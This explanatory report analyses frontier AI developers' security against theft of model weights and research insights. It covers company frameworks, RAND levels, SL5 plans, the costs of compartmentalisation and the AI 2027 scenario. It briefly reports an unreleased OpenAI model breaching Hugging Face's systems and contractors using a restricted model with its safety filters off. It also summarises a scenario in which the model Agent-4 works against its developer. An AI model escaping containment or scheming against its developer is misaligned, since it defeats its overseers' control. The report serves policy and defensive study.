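Anthropic promises more if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay development as needed until it could make a strong case that it had contained the risk, along the lines of its industry-wide recommendations. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under this policy, security protects the lead, and the lead also gives Anthropic time to put strong security in place.

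Anthropic could have the kind of model most worth stealing several months before it finishes strengthening its defences. It thinks AI systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, but it aims to complete a strong majority of the major security improvements on its list by July 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by early 2027, but the goals it names don't include the July improvements. It also says it can't guarantee how well its protections will work against future attackers.

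Anthropic has changed its plans for isolated networks more than once. According to its *Previous goals* (2026), it proposed in February to simulate work under extreme security on a very small scale. In May it postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on more immediate improvements. Early discussions had also made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototype environments, mostly to measure how much they would slow its work, but had not given them matching physical protection. It now plans to run finished models in isolated environments soon.

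#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, sets High and Critical thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The company promises not to release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also promises safeguards during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, notes that High capabilities trigger security controls but OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do at Critical.

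Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

The missing detail became more important in August 2026, when OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that this had made its work on monitoring and containment more urgent. It was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate document on how its practices fit Californian and European law, but it kept the framework as the foundation.

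#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses RAND's scale more directly. In April 2026 the company raised its security standard for misuse risks to a new "Security Level 2+". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, describes this as RAND's SL2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Nevo had criticised the company's earlier SL2 commitment because SL2 doesn't stop crime syndicates or insiders. The new standard answers his objection if the company meets it.

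| Developer | Current framework | Security it promises for models that people could misuse | What changed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 (July 2026) | ASL-3 or better, mainly against non-state attackers | In February it dropped its commitment to pause and made SL4 a recommendation for the whole industry |
| OpenAI | *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 (April 2025) | Security controls once a model reaches High, with no RAND level | In August it announced that it was rewriting the framework |
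| Google DeepMind | *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 (April 2026) | SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers | In April it raised its standard from SL2 |

For these models, none of the three companies promises on its own to keep out a capable state. But a company's security may be stronger than it promises, particularly if it is wary of making public commitments it might miss.

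### What outsiders estimate

In his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish made what he called an informed guess that most AI labs were between SL2 and SL3. He thought the companies could handle most opportunistic criminals but not well-resourced ones, and certainly not states. Ladish runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022.

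Ladish also described fast improvement. In 2022 Anthropic's entire security team was Ladish and one colleague, both part-time. Two years later the team had a few dozen people and was due to double. Even so, he thought SL5 was a long way off. RAND had suggested that some of the necessary research might take five years, which would mean 2029, but Ladish said he didn't know enough to judge that estimate.

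Thiergart's estimate, from 30 May 2025, was slightly higher. She thought most frontier developers had nearly finished SL2 and were getting to a solid SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might be starting on SL4, and that others were much further behind. She said some developers still kept weights on their researchers' own machines, though she expected this to become less common.

The two estimates suggest that a typical developer moved up by less than one level in 15 months, and the remaining levels are harder to reach. Both are personal judgements, though. Ladish and Thiergart know the companies well, but neither published a method for rating them, and both want developers to invest more in security. Thiergart's estimate is also about a year and a half old, so it doesn't reflect anything the companies did in 2026.

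An independent test would be better evidence than either estimate, but there is no agreed way to run one at the highest level. *AI Security Priorities* asked more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society to rank possible projects. Standards for top-tier red-teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Several contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests, and the paper discloses this conflict of interest.

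If most developers are still around SL3, a foreign intelligence service could try to steal a model with an ordinary operation and save its few top-priority operations for other targets. If these estimates are right, weight theft depends more on a state's decision to try than on its ability to succeed.

### Known thefts and leaks

The public record contains leaks of weights but no confirmed theft of a frontier model by a state. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. A Meta language model leaked online in 2023, and in January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak of a model that came close to GPT-4's performance. These leaks don't show how well a developer could resist a spy.

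Other thefts have taken code and documents. Thiergart cites the theft of more than 500 documents about chip design, apparently the Linwei Ding case at Google. Ladish cites Lapsus$, a loosely organised group that he half-jokingly described as teenagers. In 2022 it stole source code from Nvidia and Microsoft by tricking employees, without advanced hacking tools. If a group like that could get into two of the world's richest technology companies, a state probably could too.

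The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in 2026 a few contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key that gave them unauthorised access to Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of the most restricted American models. The access lasted several weeks, and for about two of those weeks the contractors could use Mythos without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

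The contractors could use Mythos, but the report doesn't say that they got its weights. The incident is better evidence about detection, because Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it but learned about it only from an outside tip. Anthropic also admitted that an earlier safety report had not considered the platforms the contractors used as a possible weak point. According to Ladish, the thieves who stole the plans for the F-35 fighter also started with less secure contractors. AI developers depend on many outside companies for data, software and computing.

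Developers have also struggled to contain their own AI agents during testing. In one of several incidents in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face's systems.

In September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna wrote to AI companies about the risk of theft. But a letter from one member of Congress doesn't oblige them to disclose anything, and they have good reasons not to describe their weaknesses in public.

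Ladish, like the specialists RAND consulted, thinks most state attacks never become public. His evidence is that leaked target lists from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, contain many more targets than there are publicly known attacks. A developer that learned of a theft might also keep it quiet.

### Plans to reach SL5

#### The SL5 Task Force and its draft standard

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that Thiergart and her colleagues founded in March 2025. It had about 40 members by that May, and a year after its founding, its technical group alone had about 100, including security engineers from frontier developers. The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

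*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a first draft of the requirements for Security Level 5. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though the people named don't necessarily endorse the draft. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staffing, which companies have to plan years ahead.

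The draft mainly considers a developer close to fully automating AI research. Such a developer would get more value from using its best models internally than from selling them, so it would lose less by isolating them. The draft also covers research software and model outputs, which a rival could use for distillation.

The plan puts the developer's research on a network with no outside connections. Small areas inside it, called *weight enclaves*, hold the weights. Each enclave is in a single building and runs only code that the developer has tested and approved. A physical limit on outgoing data should prevent theft even if the other defences fail. AI systems doing research run their experiments on the same network but outside the enclaves.

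The buildings would follow many of the US government's standards for rooms that hold classified information. Staff would fall into five levels according to how sensitive their access is. Only those at the highest level could enter the most secure areas unescorted, and they would have to go in pairs.

Developers can't fully meet SL5 today because current AI chips lack some of the protection it requires. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on a separate processor to keep the weights private, and commercial chip makers don't design their protections to withstand physical attacks on the hardware. New security features take years to develop, so AI companies have to ask for them long before they need them.

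Thiergart and colleagues also leave three large questions open. They don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without the government's legal powers, or whether anyone can reliably spot training data that an attacker has tampered with. The third question is whether a company can secure long-distance links between its data centres against attack by a state. If it can't, it would have to carry large amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives, and might not be able to train one model across several sites.

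The schedule may be too slow. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that the work needed to happen within one to two years and that the field was probably about three years late. The developers themselves say automated researchers could arrive in 2027 or 2028. A developer that needed six months to switch on SL5 would have to decide to do so well before it knew how capable its next model was.

#### Nevo's proposal for a national programme

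Nevo wants the US government to pay for much of this and to coordinate it from the White House over two to three years. He argues that companies won't invest enough themselves, because the public bears most of the harm from a stolen or sabotaged model. A company that spent heavily on security would also fall behind competitors that didn't.

The programme would cover hardware, software, staff, buildings and security operations. It would start with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them from scratch. In an emergency, these sites could also protect a model whose importance its developer discovered only after training. Full-scale secure data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the centres and run them with companies, much as it runs its national laboratories. The NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would test strategically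 important AI systems every three months by attacking them.

Nevo argues that developing these defences doesn't slow AI progress, because nobody has to use them until they're needed. But the defences don't protect a model until they are in use, and a spy already inside the company could copy the model before it was moved to an emergency shelter. The pilot sites would therefore help most with models that the developer recognised early in training as dangerous or valuable.

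The specialists in *AI Security Priorities* ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important project. Deterrence aims to make a rival unwilling to try, so it could help while technical defences are still weak. It would work poorly against undetected theft, though, because a government can't punish theft it doesn't know about.

### The dispute over whether state-proof security is possible

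Greenblatt expects developers to have strong security by the time they build superintelligence. He discussed what that would take with jbash, a commenter who has worked in formal security, and defined state-proof security as protection that would give a top-priority Chinese operation an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing over two years. By top priority, he meant one of the three cyber attacks that China cared about most that year. He considered state-proof security roughly equivalent to SL5 and thought developers might need something stronger soon afterwards.

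At first jbash thought Greenblatt meant one of the Chinese state's top three priorities overall, and said nothing short of not creating the model could give 80 percent protection against that for two years. After Greenblatt clarified, jbash still thought it unreasonable to expect such protection for a file that people were using, and argued that RAND's measures don't cover many standard spying techniques.

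The second objection was that companies would never adopt the measures, because the requirements for isolation and for checking suppliers would alone put them off. In jbash's experience, organisations that ask for a high level of security often reject what it requires, adopt something much weaker and treat it as equivalent. jbash later added that security strong enough to work would practically shut a developer down and leave the lead to whoever didn't adopt it.

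Anthropic's experience partly supports this. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible soon, and its prototype left out most of the physical protection. But it built the prototype to measure the loss of productivity, and it started using some of the necessary controls. That is more than one would expect from jbash's argument, though still far from SL5.

Greenblatt's standard would leave a 10 to 20 percent chance of a theft over two years. If the risk were constant, that would be about 5 to 11 percent a year, or one successful theft every 9 to 20 years on average. That is too rare for a rival to keep closing the gap by stealing weights, but the standard still allows for one well-timed theft.

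Even if jbash is right about top-priority operations, SL4 could still limit how many models a state steals. Ladish points out that advanced attacks are hard to repeat, because attackers rely on software flaws that defenders can fix once they notice them.

According to jbash, preparing for the consequences of theft would work better than trying to persuade developers to adopt extreme security. But jbash doubted that developers would prepare either, because they would have to admit that their defences would probably fail. A government could do some of the preparation without their help, for example by limiting a rival's access to the chips needed to run a stolen model.

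## What stronger security costs the leader in speed

A lead depends on the leader's speed as well as its secrecy, so security rules that slow research can shorten the lead they protect. A developer could in principle lose more of its lead to its own rules than to spies. The evidence on how much these rules slow research is mostly indirect. RAND's study of algorithmic insights describes what researchers would have to give up at each level of protection, and the Manhattan Project shows what happened when a large research effort worked under strict secrecy.

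### Why insights cost more to guard than weights

A developer can protect weights without changing most of its researchers' habits. RAND expects weights to stay on servers and off laptops from SL2 upwards, which rules out many attacks on employees' devices. Insights are spread across people, messages and code, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think isolating those insights completely is extremely difficult and perhaps infeasible.

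They list 44 ways to obtain an insight. Of these, 38 come from RAND's earlier study of weights, and the other six apply specifically to insights. They include drawing an employee out in conversation, approaching former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

The developer's own AI tools can leak insights too, since a coding assistant that can read all of a company's code might reveal one team's work to another. Fortune (2026) describes the same problem in intelligence agencies, where an assistant that has seen enough to do its job "knows too much". At the fourth level of protection, researchers could no longer use assistants that run on another company's servers. A frontier developer could use its own model instead, but would have to limit what each copy could read.

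### What each level asks of researchers

RAND's main defence for insights is *compartmentalisation*, which means dividing knowledge among groups so that no single person or break-in can reveal all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), which parallel SL1 to SL5, and show how they differ by following one request through each level at an imaginary company. One team has a training recipe that saves a lot of compute. Dr Chen, who works on training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

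| Level | How Dr Chen gets her answer | What an attacker gets by taking over her account |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | She reads the full recipe in the other team's files | Every team's insights |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who shares a summary | Her own team's work and the summary |
| ISL3 | The owner of the recipe's compartment approves a summary without technical details, and software logs the transfer | The same, with a risk of setting off an alarm by asking for more |
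| ISL4 | Two people approve the summary, which carries a hidden marker that identifies her copy | The same, even with full control of her team's servers |
| ISL5 | She doesn't know who works on the recipe, so she asks through an administrative office, and staff hand over the reviewed summary on a storage device | The same, and the attacker needs a separate operation against each compartment |

The delay is the obvious drawback, but Dr Chen also learns only what she asked about. She might otherwise have noticed a flaw in the recipe or a way to use it elsewhere, and the company would not know it had missed the idea.

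ISL4 and ISL5 also restrict researchers' lives outside work. At ISL4, staff who know sensitive insights need approval for foreign travel, must report relationships that someone could use to pressure them, and can work remotely only from approved offices. Guards may search them when they leave. At ISL5, they work in isolated buildings that meet the US government's standards for classified information, and may have to live on site. They can't work on or discuss insights outside these buildings. Only people with clearance from a single country can have access, which would exclude many foreign researchers.

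Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some of these measures could need government support and years of preparation. They expect ISL1 and ISL2 to cost little, and ISL3 to cause noticeable friction but require no more than defence contractors already do. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that strong protection against states was necessary and expensive, but disagreed about whether it was worth the cost for a particular company.

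A company could protect its weights at SL4 and its insights at only ISL2, which would avoid many of the restrictions on researchers but leave the insights open to theft by a capable state. It would avoid fewer restrictions if its weights were at SL5, because the draft standard for that level already puts research on an isolated network.

### Compartmentalisation in the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told people only what they needed to know for their own jobs. Factory workers at Oak Ridge separated uranium without knowing what it was for. This secrecy hurt research more than factory work, because physicists often couldn't tell in advance which facts they would need from other groups.

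Leo Szilard gave the most specific account of the damage in *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (1944), his notes for a conversation with Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science. In the autumn of 1940, he recalled, the authorities stopped groups working on uranium from exchanging views freely. At Columbia University, Szilard and Enrico Fermi were studying fission while Harold Urey worked on separating the type of uranium that a bomb needs. Szilard and Fermi had made the relevant measurements but had too little contact with Urey to realise that separated uranium could make a light bomb. A few British physicists who could discuss both subjects did realise it, and their government told the Americans in mid-1941.

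If Szilard was right, secrecy delayed a central discovery by up to about nine months, the time between the ban and the British message. He also thought scientists would probably have found better ways to separate uranium isotopes if more of them had known the basic facts, but he admitted that nobody could say what those ways would have been.

Szilard had personal reasons to blame Groves's rules. According to the Department of Energy, Groves saw him as troublesome at best and possibly an enemy agent, and Szilard spent the war on the margins of the project. Many of his complaints were also about who made decisions rather than secrecy. He was sometimes too pessimistic. He gave the plutonium reactors under construction little more than an even chance of running for a reasonable time, but they produced the plutonium for the first nuclear test.

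#### Why Los Alamos relaxed the rules

Groves wanted the same rules inside Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Edward Condon, its deputy director, resigned in April 1943. Seidel's *Here's your damned organization chart* reports that Condon told the director, Robert Oppenheimer, that the policy meant doing a very difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back".

The next month Oppenheimer started a weekly meeting where scientists from different divisions discussed each other's work. Groves called it a major security hazard. Oppenheimer replied that people who understood the project would see why it had to be secret. Under the compromise described in the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, scientists could attend but technicians could not, and Groves banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at other sites, even though Los Alamos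 needed that information.

The laboratory accepted strict controls on outside contact in return for freer discussion inside. Soldiers guarded the gates, censors read the mail, and until late 1944 residents could leave the area only in emergencies. This isolation is unpleasant for staff but harms research less than keeping scientists from talking to each other. An AI developer could similarly put its researchers on a closed site and let them speak freely there.

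There is no good measure of how much openness helped the Manhattan Project. According to Shortform's *Richard Feynman, The Manhattan Project, and a New World*, a summary of Feynman's memoir, a group doing calculations worked ten times faster after Feynman got permission to tell them what the work was for. This is one man's recollection, and the group also reorganised its work, so it can't show how much secrecy slowed the whole project.

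#### The spies inside

Two Los Alamos scientists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, passed information about the bomb to the Soviet Union without knowing about each other. Both had legitimate access, so fences and censorship did not stop them. Stricter compartments might have limited what each could reveal, but the laboratory's main task was to design the bomb, so someone had to know the design. Even with their information, the Soviet Union took four years to copy it.

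In 1970 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the American government classified too much scientific and technical information and could classify perhaps 90 percent less. It found secrecy more worthwhile close to design and production than in research. By this reasoning, an AI developer should guard finished weights more strictly than early ideas. But nuclear production took huge factories, whereas a rival AI developer can use a stolen training method as soon as it has the chips and the engineers. Early ideas in AI may therefore deserve more secrecy than the task force would have recommended.

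### Weighing the slowdown against the risk of theft

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose security slows a leader's research by 10 percent. The leader then loses 1.2 months of progress a year. To see whether the protection is worth it, compare that loss with the months of lead it can expect to save:

expected months saved a year = cut in the yearly chance of a theft × months of lead that a theft would cost

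The rival in the earlier example is six months behind and needs one month to get a stolen model working, so a theft would shorten the lead by five months. If security cuts the yearly chance of theft from 50 to 10 percent, it saves the leader two months a year on average, which is more than the 1.2 months the leader loses to slower research. If the security rules slowed research by 20 percent, the leader would lose 2.4 months a year, which is more than the two months saved.

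The table shows how many percentage points security must take off the yearly chance of theft to pay for itself.

| Months of lead that a theft would cost | Research slows by 3% | Research slows by 10% | Research slows by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 36 points | Never pays | Never pays |
| 5 months | 7 points | 24 points | 72 points |
| 12 months | 3 points | 10 points | 30 points |

Strict security is hard to justify for a model already on sale, which a thief might find useful for only a month or two. It is much easier to justify for an unreleased model that could speed up the thief's research. Faster research doesn't change the comparison much, because each month of the leader's progress then contains more research, whether the leader loses that month to security or a thief gains it by stealing the model.

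The example makes security look better than it is in one way, because it ignores later years. The leader loses another 1.2 months to a slowdown every year, but it may regain some of what it loses in a theft if the thief can't keep up afterwards. The example also leaves out a benefit of compartments, which limit what employees can gossip about or take to a new employer and so slow down rivals who never steal anything.

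A leader can slow itself down less by applying the strictest rules only when it has a model worth stealing. Suppose it applies them for six months, a theft in that time would erase 12 months of its lead, and the rules cut the chance of theft from 50 to 20 percent. The rules would then save 3.6 months of lead on average, so they would be worth having if they slowed research by less than 60 percent. But, as with SL5, the company has to prepare long before it knows whether it will need the protection.

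The real slowdown could be well above or below 10 percent. Anthropic built its prototype isolated environments largely to find out.

### Why a company may not pay for it

Strict security may not benefit the company that adopts it, even if it benefits the country. Nevo's argument that the public bears most of the harm from a theft is stronger when the leading companies are close together. A model has typically held the top spot on Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks. A company that loses 1.2 months (about five weeks) a year to security could soon lose first place to an American competitor that spends less on it.

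The country also gains little if only one company improves its security. Suppose three American developers have equally good models and each has a 40 percent chance of losing its weights to China in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that China gets at least one model is 78 percent. If one company cuts its own risk to 10 percent, that chance falls only to 68 percent. If all three do, it falls to 27 percent. In practice, one company's improvement would probably reduce the chance even less, since China could target the other two more heavily.

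Companies have some reason of their own to protect insights, because competitors could also use them. This may be enough for them to adopt ISL1 and ISL2, which cost little. For the higher levels, a rule covering every American developer would stop companies from losing ground to each other, and government funding could pay for buildings and vetting. Neither would prevent the slowdown relative to China. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so they don't need to guard them after release, though they may still want to protect their methods.

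### Whether better security encourages racing

Better security also makes countries want to win more. Coming first matters less when model weights are easy to steal, so protecting them gives each government more reason to hurry.

Suppose a winner would keep a 12-month lead if nobody stole its model and a one-month lead if someone did. Cutting the chance of theft from 80 percent to 10 percent would raise its expected lead from 3.2 months to 10.9 months.

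Aschenbrenner argues that a longer lead gives the winner time for safety checks. A lead of 3.2 months would leave hardly any time for them. Poor security can also push a leader to hurry, because a leader that expects a theft has reason to use its advantage while it lasts.

Which effect is larger depends partly on how hard countries are already racing. If they are going almost as fast as they can, a bigger prize will speed them up only slightly, and the extra room to slow down matters more. If they are holding back because they expect to copy the winner, better security could start a race. Greater pressure to win also affects everyone from the start, while extra time helps only if the winner uses it for safety. A government that has just won a race may prefer to use that time to get further ahead.

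## How forecasts and scenarios treat weight theft

Anyone who forecasts a race between American and Chinese AI has to decide whether China steals the best American models, and how often. The most detailed such forecast is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo published in April 2025 with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. It describes an imagined future month by month, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The writers considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

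### The theft in *AI 2027*

In AI 2027, the leading American company is OpenBrain and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. By mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind. Chinese spies already steal algorithmic secrets regularly, but the weights are better guarded, and the spies think they may get only one chance before OpenBrain tightens its security. They could steal Agent-1, which makes OpenBrain's algorithmic research about 50 percent faster, or wait for a better model and risk being shut out. Banerjee expects a patient thief to face the same choice.

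In the scenario AI 2027, China waits for a stronger model before stealing one from OpenBrain, the fictional leading US AI company. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the company's research speed and which it does not release. China steals Agent-2 in February. OpenBrain notices the theft and tells the White House, which adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. Russia tries to steal the same model but fails because it started infiltrating the company too late.

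DeepCent is two months behind in August and still two months behind in October. The table compares the lead at three points, using research speeds from the scenario and its supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025). The last row adds up OpenBrain's research over the months by which DeepCent trails, with rough interpolation between the published speeds.

| | Just before the theft | August 2027 | August 2027 if DeepCent had stayed six months behind |
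|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCent's lag | 6 months | 2 months | 6 months |
| OpenBrain's research multiplier | 3 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenBrain's lead in ordinary algorithmic research | About 13 months | About 35 months | About 58 months |

The theft cuts the calendar lead by two-thirds, but the capability gap still grows because AI has made research much faster. If DeepCent had not stolen Agent-2, it would probably have fallen more than six months behind, so the last column may understate what it gained.

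The shorter calendar lead gives OpenBrain a reason not to pause for safety. In September its safety team finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company, and asks to stop using it. Executives answer that DeepCent is only two months behind. The scenario then splits into two endings, one in which OpenBrain slows down and one in which it races on.

### What keeps the American lead alive

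In the scenario, DeepCent works at half OpenBrain's pace in August, "mainly due to the compute deficit". China has 10 percent of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent uses almost all of it. OpenBrain has 20 percent, and American companies together have 70 percent.

A two-to-one advantage in compute only weakly explains such a large difference in speed. In the formula used earlier for a thief's research speed, a thief with half the leader's compute works at half the leader's speed if *k* is 1, and at 71 percent of it if *k* is 0.5. Dean's multipliers for August, 10 for DeepCent and 25 for OpenBrain, would require a *k* of about 1.3.

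The age of the stolen model probably explains much of the rest of DeepCent's lag. Dean puts DeepCent's multiplier at 4 and OpenBrain's at 5 in April, two months after the theft, so DeepCent was working at 80 percent of OpenBrain's speed. By August it had fallen to 40 percent, because OpenBrain had spent those months improving and using Agent-3 while DeepCent was still building on Agent-2. The scenario therefore relies as much on the view that stolen models become outdated quickly as on the view that compute decides who leads.

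The compute advantage may also be smaller in reality. Going by Epoch AI's estimates, a fully centralised Chinese project could match a single company such as OpenAI on chips. The scenario's remedy is a White House plan to give OpenBrain its competitors' data centres using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute to 50 percent.

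Sabotage also helps the leader in Dean's estimates, which are guesses about AI systems that do not exist. American cyber attacks slow DeepCent's research by 10 percent in August and 40 percent in December, while Chinese attacks slow OpenBrain's by 3 and 5 percent in those months.

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's lead depends on China not stealing its Agent-3 or Agent-4 models. Compute and faster progress let OpenBrain recover from one theft, but it needs better security to prevent another.

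### The forecast of security levels

Dean splits RAND's scale in two, because a company can protect its weights well and its secrets badly. A *weights security level* (WSL) of 4 means a 95 percent chance of stopping an ordinary state operation from stealing a frontier model's weights within two months. A *secrets security level* (SSL) measures how well the company protects the 10 kilobytes of text, perhaps 1,700 words, that would most help a rival from what it learned in the past month. To reach a given SSL, the company must have a 95 percent chance of keeping the matching class of attacker from getting more than one kilobyte of that text, about a paragraph.

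The two-month limit makes sense in a fast takeoff, since a model stolen after that may be out of date. The 95 percent standard applies to each attempt, so a state that made ten independent attempts against a company at WSL4 would have about a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

The table shows Dean's path for OpenBrain. Staff with access are those allowed to see more than a tenth of the most useful recent information.

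| Date | Weights | Secrets | Staff with access to key secrets | Of these, leaking to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | WSL2 | SSL1 | 1,000 | 5 |
| December 2025 | WSL2 | SSL2 | 1,500 | 10 |
| December 2026 | WSL3 | SSL2 | 2,000 | 20 |
| April 2027 | WSL3 | SSL3 | 300 | 3 |
| August 2027 | WSL4 | SSL3 | 200 | 1 |
| December 2027 | WSL5 | SSL5 | 100 | 0 |

The starting figure of five compromised employees in 1,000 comes from the share of spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project. Dean expects the share of compromised employees to double by late 2026 as China pays more attention. He gives two dates for when OpenBrain reaches SSL5, 2028 in his text, after another three to six months of work, and December 2027 in his figures.

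DeepCent starts with almost no protection because it publishes its models, but it matches OpenBrain at WSL3 by the end of 2026 and has better security by April 2027. According to Dean, this happens because the Chinese government fears American sabotage and has already begun moving its researchers and chips into a single guarded zone.

Dean's forecast for OpenBrain starts modestly. Thiergart's estimate for most leading developers in May 2025 was slightly ahead of it, although the two use different definitions. The last steps are much more ambitious. Dean expects OpenBrain to go from WSL3 to WSL5 in about 12 months, with the government treating it as a top priority and AI systems doing much of the work. Even the SL5 Task Force aims only for 2028 or 2029.

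#### An error in the arithmetic

Dean writes that stealing secrets takes around a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, and gives the amounts as 1 kilobyte and 2 terabytes a month. But:

2 terabytes ÷ 1 kilobyte = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,000 bytes = 2,000,000,000

The correct ratio is two billion, 2,000 times Dean's figure. The mistake does not hurt his argument, because a larger ratio makes secrets even harder to protect than he claimed. A limit on outgoing data can slow the theft of a file of several terabytes, but it cannot stop an employee from remembering a secret that fits in a paragraph.

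### What security professionals predicted

Dean based some of his estimates on two polls at workshops run by FAR.Labs. The first took place in Berkeley on 16 November 2024, and 27 of the 30 participants answered.

| Statement | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030 | 78% (21 people) | 15% (4) | 7% (2) |
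| No company will achieve SL5 for its weights without legal pressure and help from the US government | 63% (17) | 19% (5) | 19% (5) |
| If AI security became the government's top defence priority, with over $100 billion, a developer could reach SL5 in under six months | 22% (6) | 22% (6) | 56% (15) |

The 78 percent is the share of people who agreed, not the probability of a theft. Someone who agrees that a theft will "most likely" happen presumably puts the chance above half. Even a 50 percent chance over the five years to 2030 is about 13 percent a year if the risk is the same each year. That is above the 5 to 11 percent a year that Greenblatt's standard for state-proof security would allow.

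The second poll, held online on 23 January 2025, asked for probabilities, but only ten people took part. On average, they gave the US government a 47 percent chance of learning of the theft within a month if a state stole frontier weights in 2027. They gave a 42 percent chance that Stargate, OpenAI's giant data-centre project, or a site of similar size would meet SL5 before 2028. They gave even odds that a group of 200 top researchers on an American government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced employee, and a 32 percent chance for a Chinese project.

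Dean raised the first two estimates because AI advances faster in the scenario and the government gets more involved, and then wrote both events into the story. If the events were independent, the chance of both would be about one in five on the poll's own figures. They are probably linked, since a government that discovers a theft has more reason to pay for better security, but the scenario still describes a more favourable response from the US government than the specialists expected.

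The 27 attendees are a small sample, and people at an AI security workshop are likely to worry about theft more than most, though they also know more about it. They agreed most strongly that a theft is likely. They were less sure how the government would respond, which matters more for what happens to the lead afterwards.

### Whether China would steal only one model

One reader of *AI 2027* thought it naive to suppose that China could steal the weights only once or twice when it already had spies inside OpenBrain. He added that it could also distil the models from their outputs. One of the scenario's writers agreed that a second theft was very plausible and said they had considered it a toss-up. They settled on one theft partly because OpenBrain and the national security agencies could quickly make another much harder and slower to prepare. They also thought China had less to gain from a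 second theft once it was only two or three months behind.

The second reason is not convincing in this scenario. By September 2027 Agent-4 makes algorithmic research about 50 times faster, so two months of OpenBrain's work equal more than eight years at the ordinary pace, which would be a huge gain for a thief. The better argument is that DeepCent would need time to adapt the stolen model, and a month or two of adaptation could use up most of that gain.

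Greenblatt, who commented on the scenario before its release, partly agreed with the critic. He found the forecast of SL5 by December 2027 vaguely plausible, but thought China would probably have stolen weights a second time, taking either Agent-3 or Agent-4. He noted that OpenBrain builds only three main models before its security becomes very good, so a thief who took two would have most of them.

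Greenblatt's main doubt concerned the limits on outgoing data that OpenBrain introduces after the first theft. The writers assume that Agent-3 takes up about 10 terabytes and that these limits would stretch a theft to more than three months. Greenblatt had become less optimistic about them because developers were getting more of their progress from reinforcement learning on smaller models, and because a thief might compress the weights further than he had thought. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would fill about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. A connection that needed three months to transfer Agent-3 would transfer a model of that size in under four weeks.

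He also thought Dean should have considered distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. Reinforcement learning might produce most of a model's value, and a rival could copy some of that value through distillation. He expected this to make a moderate difference, since a company that protects its secrets well probably has to block distillation too.

### Greenblatt's expectations by stage

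In *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, Greenblatt describes the stages in which he expects security to change as AI improves. Dean's forecast fits these stages fairly closely.

| What AI can do | Greenblatt's expected security | What he expects to happen | OpenBrain in Dean's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up the labour in AI research tenfold | SL3 at most | A state that wants the model can easily steal it | WSL3 in April 2027 |
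| Outperform the best human experts | SL4 at most | A state probably steals it | WSL4 in August 2027 |
| Far exceed human ability | Enough to prevent theft | Probably no theft | WSL5 in December 2027 |

The stages match the dates only approximately. Greenblatt's tenfold figure covers only researchers' labour, which speeds up more than research as a whole because experiments still need chips.

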